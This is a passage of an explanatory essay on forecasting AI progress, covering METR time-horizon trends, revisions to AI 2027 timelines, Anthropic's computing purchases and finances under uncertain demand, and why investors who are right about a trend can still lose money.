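| The same, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the high end of its interval (106 minutes) | January 2026 | 1 month late |

The forecast was wrong unless METR greatly underestimated the older model's time horizon and greatly overestimated the newer one's. That combination is unlikely because both models attempted largely the same tasks, so an unusual set of tasks would tend to shift both estimates in the same direction.

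METR's change to a larger task suite doesn't explain the miss either. On the old suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 56 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's was 289 minutes. On the 207-day trend, the horizon would have reached 289 minutes in June 2026, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 seven months earlier, in November 2025.

In February 2026 the horizon was 1.9 doublings above the trend. That is about two standard deviations by Farmer and Lafond's formula, using the random variation of about 0.9 doublings a year estimated earlier for METR's data. This slightly understates the surprise, because the 0.9 estimate already includes Claude Opus 4.6. Either progress was unusually fast that year by chance, or the growth rate had risen. METR had raised the second possibility in 2025, when it tentatively suggested a four-month doubling time. Even that rate puts the 12-hour horizon in May 2026, three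 months later than it actually arrived.

### The expert panel's forecast for the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had much more recent data than METR did in 2025. Its survey opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the general public.

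On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which was 3 hours 6 minutes. This was longer than the public's median for the end of the year. On a logarithmic scale, nine tenths of the growth experts had expected over eight months appeared within 18 days. Some of the surprise came from the delay between a model's release and its appearance on METR's page, which meant the starting figure of 1.5 hours was already somewhat out of date. A horizon that doubles every four months from 1.5 hours reaches 6.4 hours by the end of December.

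The question closes in four weeks. If 3 hours 6 minutes is still the longest published horizon then, the experts' forecast will have been only 10% too high. However, the forecast could turn out close only because measurements of progress are missing. METR warns that it may measure models late or skip some altogether, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes its task suite as nearly saturated, meaning the best models already succeed at most of the tasks.

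### How fast is reality moving compared with *AI 2027*?

*AI 2027* predicted dozens of details about the years before its main milestones, so readers can check it before those milestones are due. Its authors graded these predictions themselves in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026). For each quantity, they estimated how fast it had moved relative to the scenario, where 1 means exactly on pace. For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when they published *AI 2027* in April 2025, and the scenario had it reaching $500 billion by June. It reached that value by October, so six months of real time covered about two months of the scenario, a pace of roughly a third.

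The overall result in February 2026 was about 65%. OpenAI's run rate was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was far behind. The scenario had it rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.

The grade depends heavily on how the results are combined. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category to keep them from dominating. Without this step, the average would have been 75% and the median 84%. The grade for time horizons also depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical simulation from the authors' model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they had originally shared, which contained an error.

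According to a comment by one of the graders on the blog Second Thoughts, the grade for AI's effect on the speed of AI research was low mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025, not because growth had been slow since then. The lower estimate made progress appear to be behind the forecast even before the scenario began.

By August 2026 the group had raised its estimate of the overall pace to 70–90%. The new figure isn't directly comparable with the 65%, because the group had removed older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. One of those scores, for SWE-bench Verified, had been among the worst misses. The scenario did worse on politics. In it, China's government consolidates the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign that this had happened.

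Dividing the scenario's waiting time by the pace of progress gives a revised waiting time, and so a date. *AI 2027* has AI advance from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 32 to 51 months, which moves the period to late 2027 through mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

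This calculation is less reliable than it looks, because the scenario's curve gets steeper. A typical simulation at the speed of *AI 2027* reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Reaching that from Claude Mythos Preview's horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes requires 5.3 doublings in less than nine months, or about one every seven weeks. Progress can therefore be on pace in early 2026 and well behind by December. However, METR's tasks are too short to measure a three-week horizon.

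### How the forecasters changed their dates

Forecasters can also be judged by how much they change their minds. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the median dates that Kokotajlo and Lifland have given for AGI, which they now define as AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table's last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that they announced in April 2026.

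| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Before 2025, both forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier by decades. They moved them later during 2025, then earlier again in 2026. In August 2026, their group reported only a slight further shift earlier.

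In 2025 they moved their dates later, even though time horizons were growing faster than METR's long-run trend. Kokotajlo was instead comparing progress with *AI 2027*, which had predicted even faster growth. In November 2025 he wrote that things were going somewhat slower than the scenario.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research also lowered their estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029, from 25% to about 15%. METR later raised its first estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%. If the horizon doubles every four months, that increase equals two and a half months of progress, so some of the disappointment with GPT-5 may have come from METR's low first estimate.

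#### Changes of definition

Some of the movement in the table comes from changes in what was being forecast. Kokotajlo's median fell from about 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 that November, but the first date was for human-level machine intelligence and the second was for a "point of no return", which could come before AGI. His 2023 forecast of 2027 was for AI that could automate 99% of the jobs people were then doing fully remotely, so we can't tell from these dates alone how much his view of the technology had changed.

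*AI 2027* followed a modal scenario, but several newspapers compared its 2027 date with the authors' later medians. A forecast's mode is the most likely single year, while its median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The mode is earlier than the median when the distribution has a long late tail. The comparison made the authors' change of mind in 2025 look larger than it was, since Kokotajlo's median for AGI was already 2028 when the scenario came out.

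#### Changes of method

Lifland moved his forecasts later in 2025 largely because he changed his models. The only new evidence about AI behind the moves was METR's finding that AI tools had slowed programmers down. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) describes corrections he made in May after feedback from readers, which lengthened his timelines noticeably but not greatly. In July he moved his AGI median to 2033, citing model corrections and the METR finding. In November he moved it to 2035 because of early results from the AI Futures Model.

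The 2026 changes came from both revised methods and new evidence. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project explains that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of how long the time horizon currently takes to double from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

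A simple exponential shows how much each change matters. From an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, a horizon of three working years is 12 doublings away. That takes 66 months at the old doubling time and 48 months at the new one. Lowering the threshold to one year saves another 6 months. So about three quarters of the combined shift comes from the faster doubling and the rest from the lower threshold. Growth accelerates in Kokotajlo's actual model, so his date moved by less than this.

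Part of the change in the estimated growth rate came from METR's switch to a larger task suite, which shortened its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. But the time horizons of newly released models also continued the fast trend, which was new evidence that the growth rate really had risen.

#### Learning from new evidence

Evidence of learning is clearest when the same people answer the same question twice. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants moved by no more than one point. A changed definition can't explain the increase, but the rise was small, and the question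 was about the size of AI's impact rather than when any milestone would arrive.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also describes changing a forecast because of repeated surprises. It explains that one unusually good model isn't much of a reason to change a forecast, since some releases will always be large jumps. But Claude Opus 4.6 was again above expectations, only a few months after Claude Opus 4.5 and an OpenAI coding model had both been well above them.

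Lifland drew a different lesson from his own record and still adds time to his model's dates, in case the model contains mistakes or leaves something out. In April 2025 he therefore forecast the superhuman coder for 2030, although his model gave December 2028. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate than the model's date. He adds less time than before because the new model has had more testing.

### Forecasts that come due soon

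Some forecasts for 2027 are specific enough to test. Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI systems by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that this forecast will be clearly proven wrong by the middle of that year. Its author instead expects that by early 2027, AI might make research engineering at leading companies about twice as fast. The AI would also succeed more often than not at tasks that take one of the company's skilled engineers a full working day, if that engineer doesn't know the task well.

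*METR Time Horizons* (2026) calculates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Its reason is that AI companies have been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Once this spending is a sizeable share of their total spending on computing power, it can't keep growing so much faster than the total. METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up since October 2025, which counts against a slowdown in 2026, but the forecast still has a year left to come true.

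## How do AI companies buy computing capacity before they know when demand will come?

AI companies have to order computing capacity based on forecasts of demand, because building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two. A company that placed orders in early 2026 had to guess how much capacity its customers would want in 2027 or 2028. It has to turn customers away if it orders too little, and it still has to pay for the extra machines if it orders too much.

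In a February 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive explained how he decides on purchases of computing capacity before he knows when demand will come. Amodei forecasts the arrival of a "country of geniuses in a data center", his term for AI that at least matches Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can do digital work using the same interfaces as people. He gave it a 90% chance of arriving within ten years and roughly even odds of arriving within one to three.

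He was less sure how soon revenue would follow. He thought AI could take one or two years after the milestone to bring in trillions of dollars a year, or possibly five, although he was sceptical of such a long delay. Large companies adopt even an easily installed coding tool months later than start-ups do, because their lawyers and security teams have to approve it and managers have to plan how thousands of developers will use it. Medical revenue could take longer still, since companies have to test, manufacture and win approval for each new drug. The revenue date is more uncertain than the milestone date because it also depends on the length of this lag.

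### Amodei's trillion-dollar example

Anthropic's revenue run rate had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million at the end of 2023 to $1 billion a year later and roughly $10 billion at the start of 2026. Two more years of tenfold growth would take it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Amodei considered ordering $1 trillion a year of computing capacity to start then, a commitment he put at $5 trillion over five years. If revenue reached $800 billion instead of $1 trillion, he said, there would be "no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". He said he would also go bankrupt if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, or if his forecast was off by a year.

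The table shows the shortfall in each case. The third column is based on revenue that stops growing at the end of 2027, and the last column is based on revenue that keeps growing at the same rate through 2028.

| Growth in 2026 and 2027 | Run rate at end of 2027 | 2028 shortfall if growth stops | 2028 shortfall if growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $1 trillion | none | none |
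| Just under ninefold a year | $800 billion | $200 billion | none over the whole year |
| Fivefold a year | $250 billion | $750 billion | $380 billion |
| Tenfold a year, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion | $610 billion |

Amodei's $800 billion case would bankrupt a company only if growth had stopped. If revenue were still growing tenfold a year, it would go from $800 billion to $1 trillion in about five weeks, and the company could probably borrow enough to cover those weeks. The other two cases are much worse. Their shortfalls, shown in the last column, are three to five times Anthropic's cash and short-term investments in June 2026, which Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts at about $132 billion. Staff and other costs would add to the shortfalls. Reselling unused capacity would reduce them, but there might be few buyers if demand had slowed across the industry.

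The faster demand grows, the more an error in timing costs a company that has to decide how much capacity to buy for a fixed date. If demand grows tenfold a year, a forecast that is one month early overestimates demand by 21%, and one that is a year early overestimates it by a factor of ten. Faster growth does, however, make the forecast date itself less sensitive to measurement errors.

Amodei therefore ordered enough computing capacity to support hundreds of billions of dollars of revenue instead of trillions. He accepted that Anthropic might have too little to serve all its customers if revenue grew tenfold again, and too much if growth slowed sharply. He thought Anthropic could tolerate some error because its business customers are less fickle than consumers and its profit margins are better. Anthropic had announced $50 billion of spending on US infrastructure in November 2025, while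 Amazon planned to spend $200 billion in 2026 alone (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*).

### Profit and loss as forecasting errors

Amodei also argued that an AI company's profit mostly shows whether it underestimated demand. He illustrated this with round numbers that were not Anthropic's. A company pays $100 billion a year for computing capacity. It uses half for research and training and half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, so its profit is $50 billion.

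The company committed to the $100 billion of capacity a year or two earlier, so it can change only the split between serving customers and research. If customers want just $100 billion of service, serving them takes $33 billion of capacity. The company breaks even and has $67 billion of capacity left for research. If they want $210 billion, profit rises to $110 billion, but only $30 billion of capacity is left for research. On this view, a company that makes a loss has overestimated demand and has more research capacity than it planned for.

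Forecasting errors aren't the only cause of losses in Amodei's account. In another of his examples, a model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion from customers and costs $1 billion to serve. The model earns a $2 billion profit, but in the same year the company spends $10 billion training its successor. The company loses money even if it forecast demand perfectly, and it keeps losing money until training costs stop growing so fast.

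### The newsvendor problem

Operations researchers have a standard model for buying before demand is known, called the newsvendor problem. A newspaper seller has to buy the day's papers in the morning. Any left over are worthless by evening, but buying too few means losing sales.

The seller should keep adding papers until the expected gain from one more equals the expected loss. Let F(Q) be the probability that demand is no higher than Q. With Q papers, the last one sells with probability 1 − F(Q), which avoids the cost of a shortage. It goes unsold with probability F(Q), which adds the cost of an excess. These balance when

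**F(Q) = cost of shortage ÷ (cost of shortage + cost of excess)**

In Amodei's round numbers, a dollar of capacity used to serve customers brings in $3. The company therefore misses out on $2 of profit for each dollar of capacity it lacks, and loses $1 for each dollar it doesn't need. The formula gives 2/(2 + 1), or 2/3, so the company should buy enough to meet demand in two cases out of three.

This fraction depends on what the company does with the rest of its capacity. If unused machines are worth half their price to its researchers, each excess dollar of capacity costs it only 50 cents, and the fraction rises to 80%. If the company always buys a dollar of research capacity with every dollar of serving capacity, an extra pair costs $2 and earns $3, so the fraction is only 1/3.

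The same rule works for dates. With a fraction of 2/3, the company should order capacity for a boom if the chance that the boom arrives by the delivery date is more than 1/3. Suppose the capacity is due in early 2028 and revenue follows Amodei's milestone by at least a year, so the milestone has to arrive by early 2027. If his 50% is spread evenly over three years, the chance of that is only about 17%, well below 1/3. So in early 2026, even a company that couldn't go bankrupt should not have ordered capacity for the trillions of dollars of revenue that the milestone might bring by early 2028.

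The formula maximises average profit, but a company that goes bankrupt can't recover its losses in a later year. The next table shows what happens when the company must avoid bankruptcy. It uses the three levels of demand from Amodei's example, with made-up probabilities, and again assumes $3 of revenue per dollar of capacity. It leaves out research and all other costs except capacity.

| Capacity bought per year | Profit if demand is $1 trillion (40%) | If $250 billion (30%) | If $100 billion (30%) | Average |
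|---|---|---|---|---|
| $333 billion | $667 billion | −$83 billion | −$233 billion | $172 billion |
| $232 billion | $464 billion | $18 billion | −$132 billion | $151 billion |
| $83 billion | $167 billion | $167 billion | $17 billion | $122 billion |

The newsvendor formula recommends the largest purchase, which has the highest average profit. But if demand is only $100 billion, the company loses $233 billion in a year. With $132 billion in reserve, it has a 30% chance of going bankrupt. To survive the worst case, it has to keep to

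**capacity per year ≤ lowest revenue it must survive + reserves ÷ years that revenue stays that low**

The limit for surviving one bad year is $232 billion, shown in the middle row. Buying this smaller amount reduces average profit by about 12% and removes the risk of bankruptcy. The limit for surviving two bad years is $166 billion. Since computing contracts often last five years or more, the length of the delay can matter as much as how low revenue is.

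### Does the caution fit the forecast?

Patel thought Amodei was buying less computing capacity than his beliefs implied. Employers worldwide pay something like $50 trillion a year in wages, so a company that really expected a country of geniuses within three years should want as much capacity as it could get. Slow adoption by customers shouldn't matter much, because if a bank or a drug company didn't want the geniuses, the AI company could have them start their own businesses or do AI research. Amodei's caution seemed to Patel to be compatible with trillions of dollars of revenue being ten years away.

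Amodei answered that the industry was buying about as much capacity as his forecast implied. He estimated that it was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of data centres in 2026 and that this amount was tripling every year, which gives around 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion per gigawatt per year, that capacity would cost $3–4.5 trillion a year. He also found it hard to see how revenue could fail to reach trillions of dollars before 2030. In his slow scenario, the milestone arrives in 2028, when revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue reaches trillions two years later.

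They also disagreed about how much extra capacity is worth. Amodei doubted that $1 trillion a year would achieve much more than $300 billion, because each extra dollar of training improves a model less than the last. Patel replied that it would matter a great deal if a competitor was spending $1 trillion. In the newsvendor formula, the cost of a shortage is higher for a company that could permanently lose its customers to a better-equipped rival. If that cost is $8 per dollar of missing capacity instead of $2, the fraction rises from 67% to 89%, and an 11% chance of a boom is enough to justify ordering for it. The limit set by survival changes only if falling behind would itself put the company out of business.

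Patel is right that Amodei's orders are poor evidence for his forecast. A company that buys as much capacity as it can while still being able to survive the bad case will buy the same amount whether it thinks the chance of a boom is 40% or 60%, because the limit depends only on its reserves and the bad case. We therefore can't infer from cautious spending whether an executive privately expects an early or a late date. Patel also asked whether Amodei expected a profit because Anthropic was systematically buying too little capacity. Amodei denied this, but a company that plans around surviving the bad case will usually be short of capacity and profitable, as Anthropic was in the second quarter of 2026.

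### What happened at Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's revenue at first grew much faster than tenfold a year. It rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, a pace that would multiply it by 37 over a full year. The company had bought its computing capacity 12 to 18 months earlier and didn't have enough to keep up. In its prospectus for a stock market listing, filed in October, Anthropic said that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

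Revenue grew 14-fold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while spending on computing grew less than fourfold. Each dollar spent on computing brought in 40 cents of revenue in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, when the company made its first operating profit. According to Amodei's account, this is what happens when a company underestimates demand.

His account also predicts that strong demand will leave less computing for research. But serving customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44% a year earlier, and Tom's Hardware estimates that training, research and internal use accounted for at least 66%. The shortage was therefore partly Anthropic's choice, because it could have served more customers by doing less research.

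The operating profit became a loss in the third quarter. The revenue and operating results below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The computing costs are estimates calculated from the filing's other figures.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing costs | $5.6 billion | $9.8 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | $2.08 | $1.73 |
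| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

New capacity arrived faster than new revenue, which fits Amodei's explanation, but computing accounts for only part of the change. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion and computing costs by about $4.3 billion, so other costs must have risen by roughly $2.7 billion to produce the loss.

Anthropic's revenue growth had also slowed. Its run rate rose 14% in October, from about $71 billion to $81 billion, according to company figures in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. That is a pace of just under fivefold a year. The run rate was still above the $68 billion it would have reached by growing tenfold a year from $10 billion. If October's pace continues, the run rate will be about $105 billion at the end of 2026 and $510 billion at the end of 2027, and will pass $1 trillion around June 2028, five months later than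 in Amodei's example. Growth may be even slower, because Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline.

#### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic has meanwhile committed to far more spending. In September, Reuters reported commitments of at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of which was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* notes that Reuters relied on an earlier, confidential version of the prospectus. Anthropic has since disclosed a total of $900.9 billion, according to NDTV Profit.

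The annual amounts are much smaller than you would expect from that total, because about half of the spending falls between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months from the end of September, which is less than its October run rate. The $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030 averages about $106 billion a year, close to the $100 billion of revenue Anthropic would have had at the end of 2027 if tenfold growth had come a year late. Through 2030, Anthropic's commitments are far closer to the bad case in Amodei's example than to the trillion-dollar one.

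AI companies still depend on further growth, because their revenue also has to cover salaries, sales costs and any additional capacity. Understanding AI concludes that Anthropic needs hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recoup its spending. Anthropic's prospectus warns that slower-than-expected growth could leave the company short of cash and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

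Most of Anthropic's customers have not committed to future purchases that would match its own spending commitments. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic now offers discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. In June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, roughly 1% of what it has since committed to spend.

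Anthropic has two other ways to limit the damage from a wrong forecast. One is to raise more money, which increases the capacity it can afford to commit to. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 10 November, proposed selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56–63 billion before fees.

An AI company can also rent existing capacity, which is faster than building its own. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent computing from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and expected to have all of it by December. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* puts the cost at about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, under contracts that run into 2029. A company that can rent within months doesn't have to forecast demand as far ahead, but this only works while another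 company has spare capacity.

### The largest buyers

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft can survive larger mistakes than Anthropic because their other businesses bring in money even if AI demand comes late. The ordinary newsvendor formula therefore suits them better, and they can order closer to the level that maximises average profit. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks their capital spending, which goes largely to data centres and the chips in them.

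| Company | Planned 2026 spending, as of January | As of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

All four companies raised their spending plans during the year, which suggests that they worried more about having too little capacity than too much. Microsoft lowered its planned spending by $5 billion between July and October, but it blamed late deliveries from suppliers. Together the four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

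Even these companies are now spending more than their businesses generate. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, relaying a Financial Times report, puts the combined free cash flow (the money left from operations after capital spending) of Google, Meta and Amazon at minus $45.2 billion for the quarter, down from plus $36.4 billion a year earlier. Microsoft's was still positive, at $18.6 billion. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* cautions that drawing on reserves or borrowing doesn't by itself show financial strain. However, a majority of fund managers in a November survey expected at least one large AI cloud company to announce a spending cut within six months.

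Spending plans for 2027 are higher still. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate that the large cloud companies could spend up to $1.163 trillion, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in. SpaceX plans to raise its spending from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua.

The cloud companies are also at risk if Anthropic's forecast is wrong. Zvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. These contracts protect the cloud companies from a drop in Anthropic's usage, but only while Anthropic can pay. If AI demand came two years late, they could be left with Anthropic's unused capacity while their other AI customers were also buying less than planned.

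## How can an investor be right about the trend and still lose?

An investor who expects AI to keep improving can buy shares in companies that should profit from it, and one who thinks those shares are overpriced can bet that they will fall. Either can be right in the end and still lose money, because most positions cost something to hold and many have to end by a certain date. Even an investor with a correct forecast earns nothing until other people change their minds and the price moves. AI companies have a similar problem when they buy computing capacity too early.

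### The cost of waiting

Money tied up in one investment can't earn a return elsewhere. Suppose a share will double in price when a milestone arrives and stay flat until then. If the milestone takes two years to arrive, the investor earns 41% a year. If it takes five years, the return is 15% a year, and if it takes ten, the return is only 7% a year, which an ordinary share fund might have beaten.

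Betting against a share is harder to sustain. A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back at a lower price. In the meantime, the short seller pays the lender a fee and any dividends. If these costs come to 10% of the original price each year and the share eventually falls by 40%, the bet profits only if the fall comes within four years. There is also no limit to how far the price can rise first.

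A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a certain date. If the share is below that price when the option expires, the buyer loses everything paid for the option, but no more. Suppose an investor expects certain shares to jump when AI reaches a time horizon of one working month. METR's published doubling times put that milestone anywhere from January 2027 to April 2028. An option that expires at the end of March 2027 pays off only if the shortest doubling time holds. One that expires at the end of December 2027 pays off under all but the longest, which puts the milestone almost four months after the option expires.

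The investor can pay for more time by buying a longer-lasting option. In the standard pricing model, the cost of an option to buy at today's price is roughly proportional to the square root of its duration, so a four-year option costs about twice as much as a one-year option. Few exchange-traded options last longer than about three years, so they can't cover most milestones in the 2030s.

### Borrowed money

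When an investor borrows to buy shares, the lender may be able to sell them before the price recovers. An investor with $100 who borrows another $100 can buy $200 of shares. Suppose the lender requires the investor to own at least 30% of the position's value. If the shares fall by about 29%, they are worth about $143, of which the investor owns $43, the minimum allowed. If the shares fall further and the investor can't add money, the lender can sell them. The investor has then lost about 57% and doesn't gain from a later recovery.

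Shleifer and Vishny show in *The Limits of Arbitrage* (1997) that an investor can lose money even when the eventual profit is certain. In their example, two identical contracts on German government bonds trade at DM240,000 in London and DM245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys the London contract, sells the Frankfurt one and deposits DM6,500 with the two exchanges as security. Whatever price the contracts settle at, the trader will make DM5,000. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to DM250,000, the Frankfurt exchange demands DM5,000 immediately. A trader who doesn't have it must close the position at a loss.

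The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management failed this way in 1998. It had bet that certain prices would converge. After Russia defaulted on its debt, panicked investors drove those prices further apart, and the fund couldn't meet its lenders' demands for more money. It had to close its positions at large losses, although it might have made significant profits if it had held them.

### Clients who withdraw

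Professional investors mostly manage other people's money, and their clients can see the results but often can't judge the strategy. After a loss, a client can't tell whether the manager was unlucky or incompetent. So the client may reasonably withdraw money, even when the manager's position has just become more attractive.

In Shleifer and Vishny's model, client withdrawals can force fund managers to sell at the worst time. The model has three dates, and its asset is certain to be worth 1 at the last. Until then, pessimistic traders hold the price down. The managers know the asset's true value, but their clients don't. For every 1% a fund loses, its clients withdraw another 0.2%.

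In the paper's numerical example, the managers start with 0.2 to invest, and the pessimists would push the price down by 0.3 on their own. The price is 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.90, and anyone who buys at this price and holds to the end is certain to make 11%. If the pessimism deepens to 0.4 at the second date, the price falls to 0.76. The managers' funds shrink by 18%, to 0.164, and the managers have to sell about 4% of the asset they hold. Buying at 0.76 and holding to the end would give a certain return of 31%. If the managers could always restore their funds to 0.2, the price would fall only to 0.80.

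Managers who foresee this problem invest less from the start if deeper pessimism is likely enough. In the example, they invest all their money at first if the chance of deeper pessimism is below 35%, but only 87% of it if the chance is 50%, even though they are sure the asset is too cheap.

Some hedge funds reduce the danger by barring withdrawals for one to three years. Clients dislike such terms because they could be stuck with a bad manager. A one-year bar might also be too short for a bet on AI, since the possible dates for the one-month horizon span 15 months. Lenders can demand repayment while clients are still barred from withdrawing, and a manager's boss may close a losing position before anyone knows whether it was a mistake. Clients are slower to leave funds with a long record of success.

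Shleifer and Vishny argue that new investors may not step in when a price gets too low, because outsiders usually lack the specialist knowledge and, after a large fall, most specialists have already invested all they can. This argument is more convincing for obscure bonds than for shares in large technology companies, which almost any investor can buy.

### Waiting for the other traders

Even informed traders with plenty of money may leave a wrong price uncorrected. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) models a share whose price is rising quickly, at first for good reasons. At some unknown date its true value stops keeping up with the price, and informed traders discover this one after another. If it takes a year for all of them to find out, a trader who has just learned of the overpricing knows only that it began some time in the past year, so she can't tell whether she is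 among the first to know or the last.

The price collapses once enough informed traders have sold. Those who sell just before the collapse do best. Those who sell much earlier miss most of the rise, and those who sell afterwards lose their gains from the bubble.

A trader therefore weighs the gain from waiting against the risk of a crash. Suppose the share is rising 3% a month faster than cash, and a crash would cut its price by 40%. Waiting another month pays on average as long as the chance of a crash in that month is below about 7%, so a trader who is certain the price will eventually collapse can still be right to hold the share. Because everyone waits, the collapse comes later than it would if traders sold as soon as they knew it was coming. If the news spreads slowly enough, the informed traders never burst the bubble, and it lasts until something else ends it.

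News can therefore cause a crash even when it contains little information. Everyone sees it at the same time, so traders who had been waiting for one another can sell together.

Abreu and Brunnermeier compare their model with the experience of two fund managers who thought technology shares were overvalued during the dotcom boom. Julian Robertson refused to buy them, and his Tiger fund closed because its returns lagged those of dotcom shares. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's $8.2 billion Quantum Fund, kept the fund invested in them and resigned in April 2000 after mounting losses. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said, referring to the last inning of a baseball game. Both men were right that prices were too high, but neither could reliably tell when they would fall.

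### How much to stake on an uncertain date

An investor with no lenders or clients can still lose by betting too much at a time. For example, an investor might be able to make the same bet every year, with a 15% chance of it paying eight times the stake and an 85% chance of losing the stake. This is similar to buying a one-year option every year on a milestone whose date is unknown. Each dollar staked returns 0.15 × 8 = $1.20 on average, so the bet is a good one.

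The Kelly criterion, which the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly published in 1956, gives the share of wealth to stake for the fastest long-run growth:

**stake = p − (1 − p)/b**

Here p is the chance of winning and b is the profit per dollar staked, which is $7 in this case. The answer is 0.15 − 0.85/7, or 2.9% of wealth. The formula comes from maximising the average growth in the logarithm of wealth,

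p × ln(1 + b × stake) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − stake)

It uses the logarithm because gains and losses multiply. After losing 50%, an investor needs a 100% gain to break even.

The next table compares the Kelly stake with three larger ones. "Typical growth" is the yearly growth rate that an investor's wealth approaches over many years.

| Share of wealth staked each year | Typical growth per year | Wealth left after five misses | Wealth after five misses and a win in year six |
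|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | +0.3% | 87% | 104% |
| 6% | 0% | 73% | 104% |
| 10% | −1.0% | 59% | 100% |
| 20% | −5.7% | 33% | 79% |

The chance of five misses in a row is 0.85⁵, or 44%. An investor who stakes 20% of their remaining money each year then has about a third of the original amount left. A win in the sixth year multiplies that by 2.4, which still leaves the investor 21% below the starting point. The investor was right to expect the milestone and got good odds every year, but lost money by betting too much each time.

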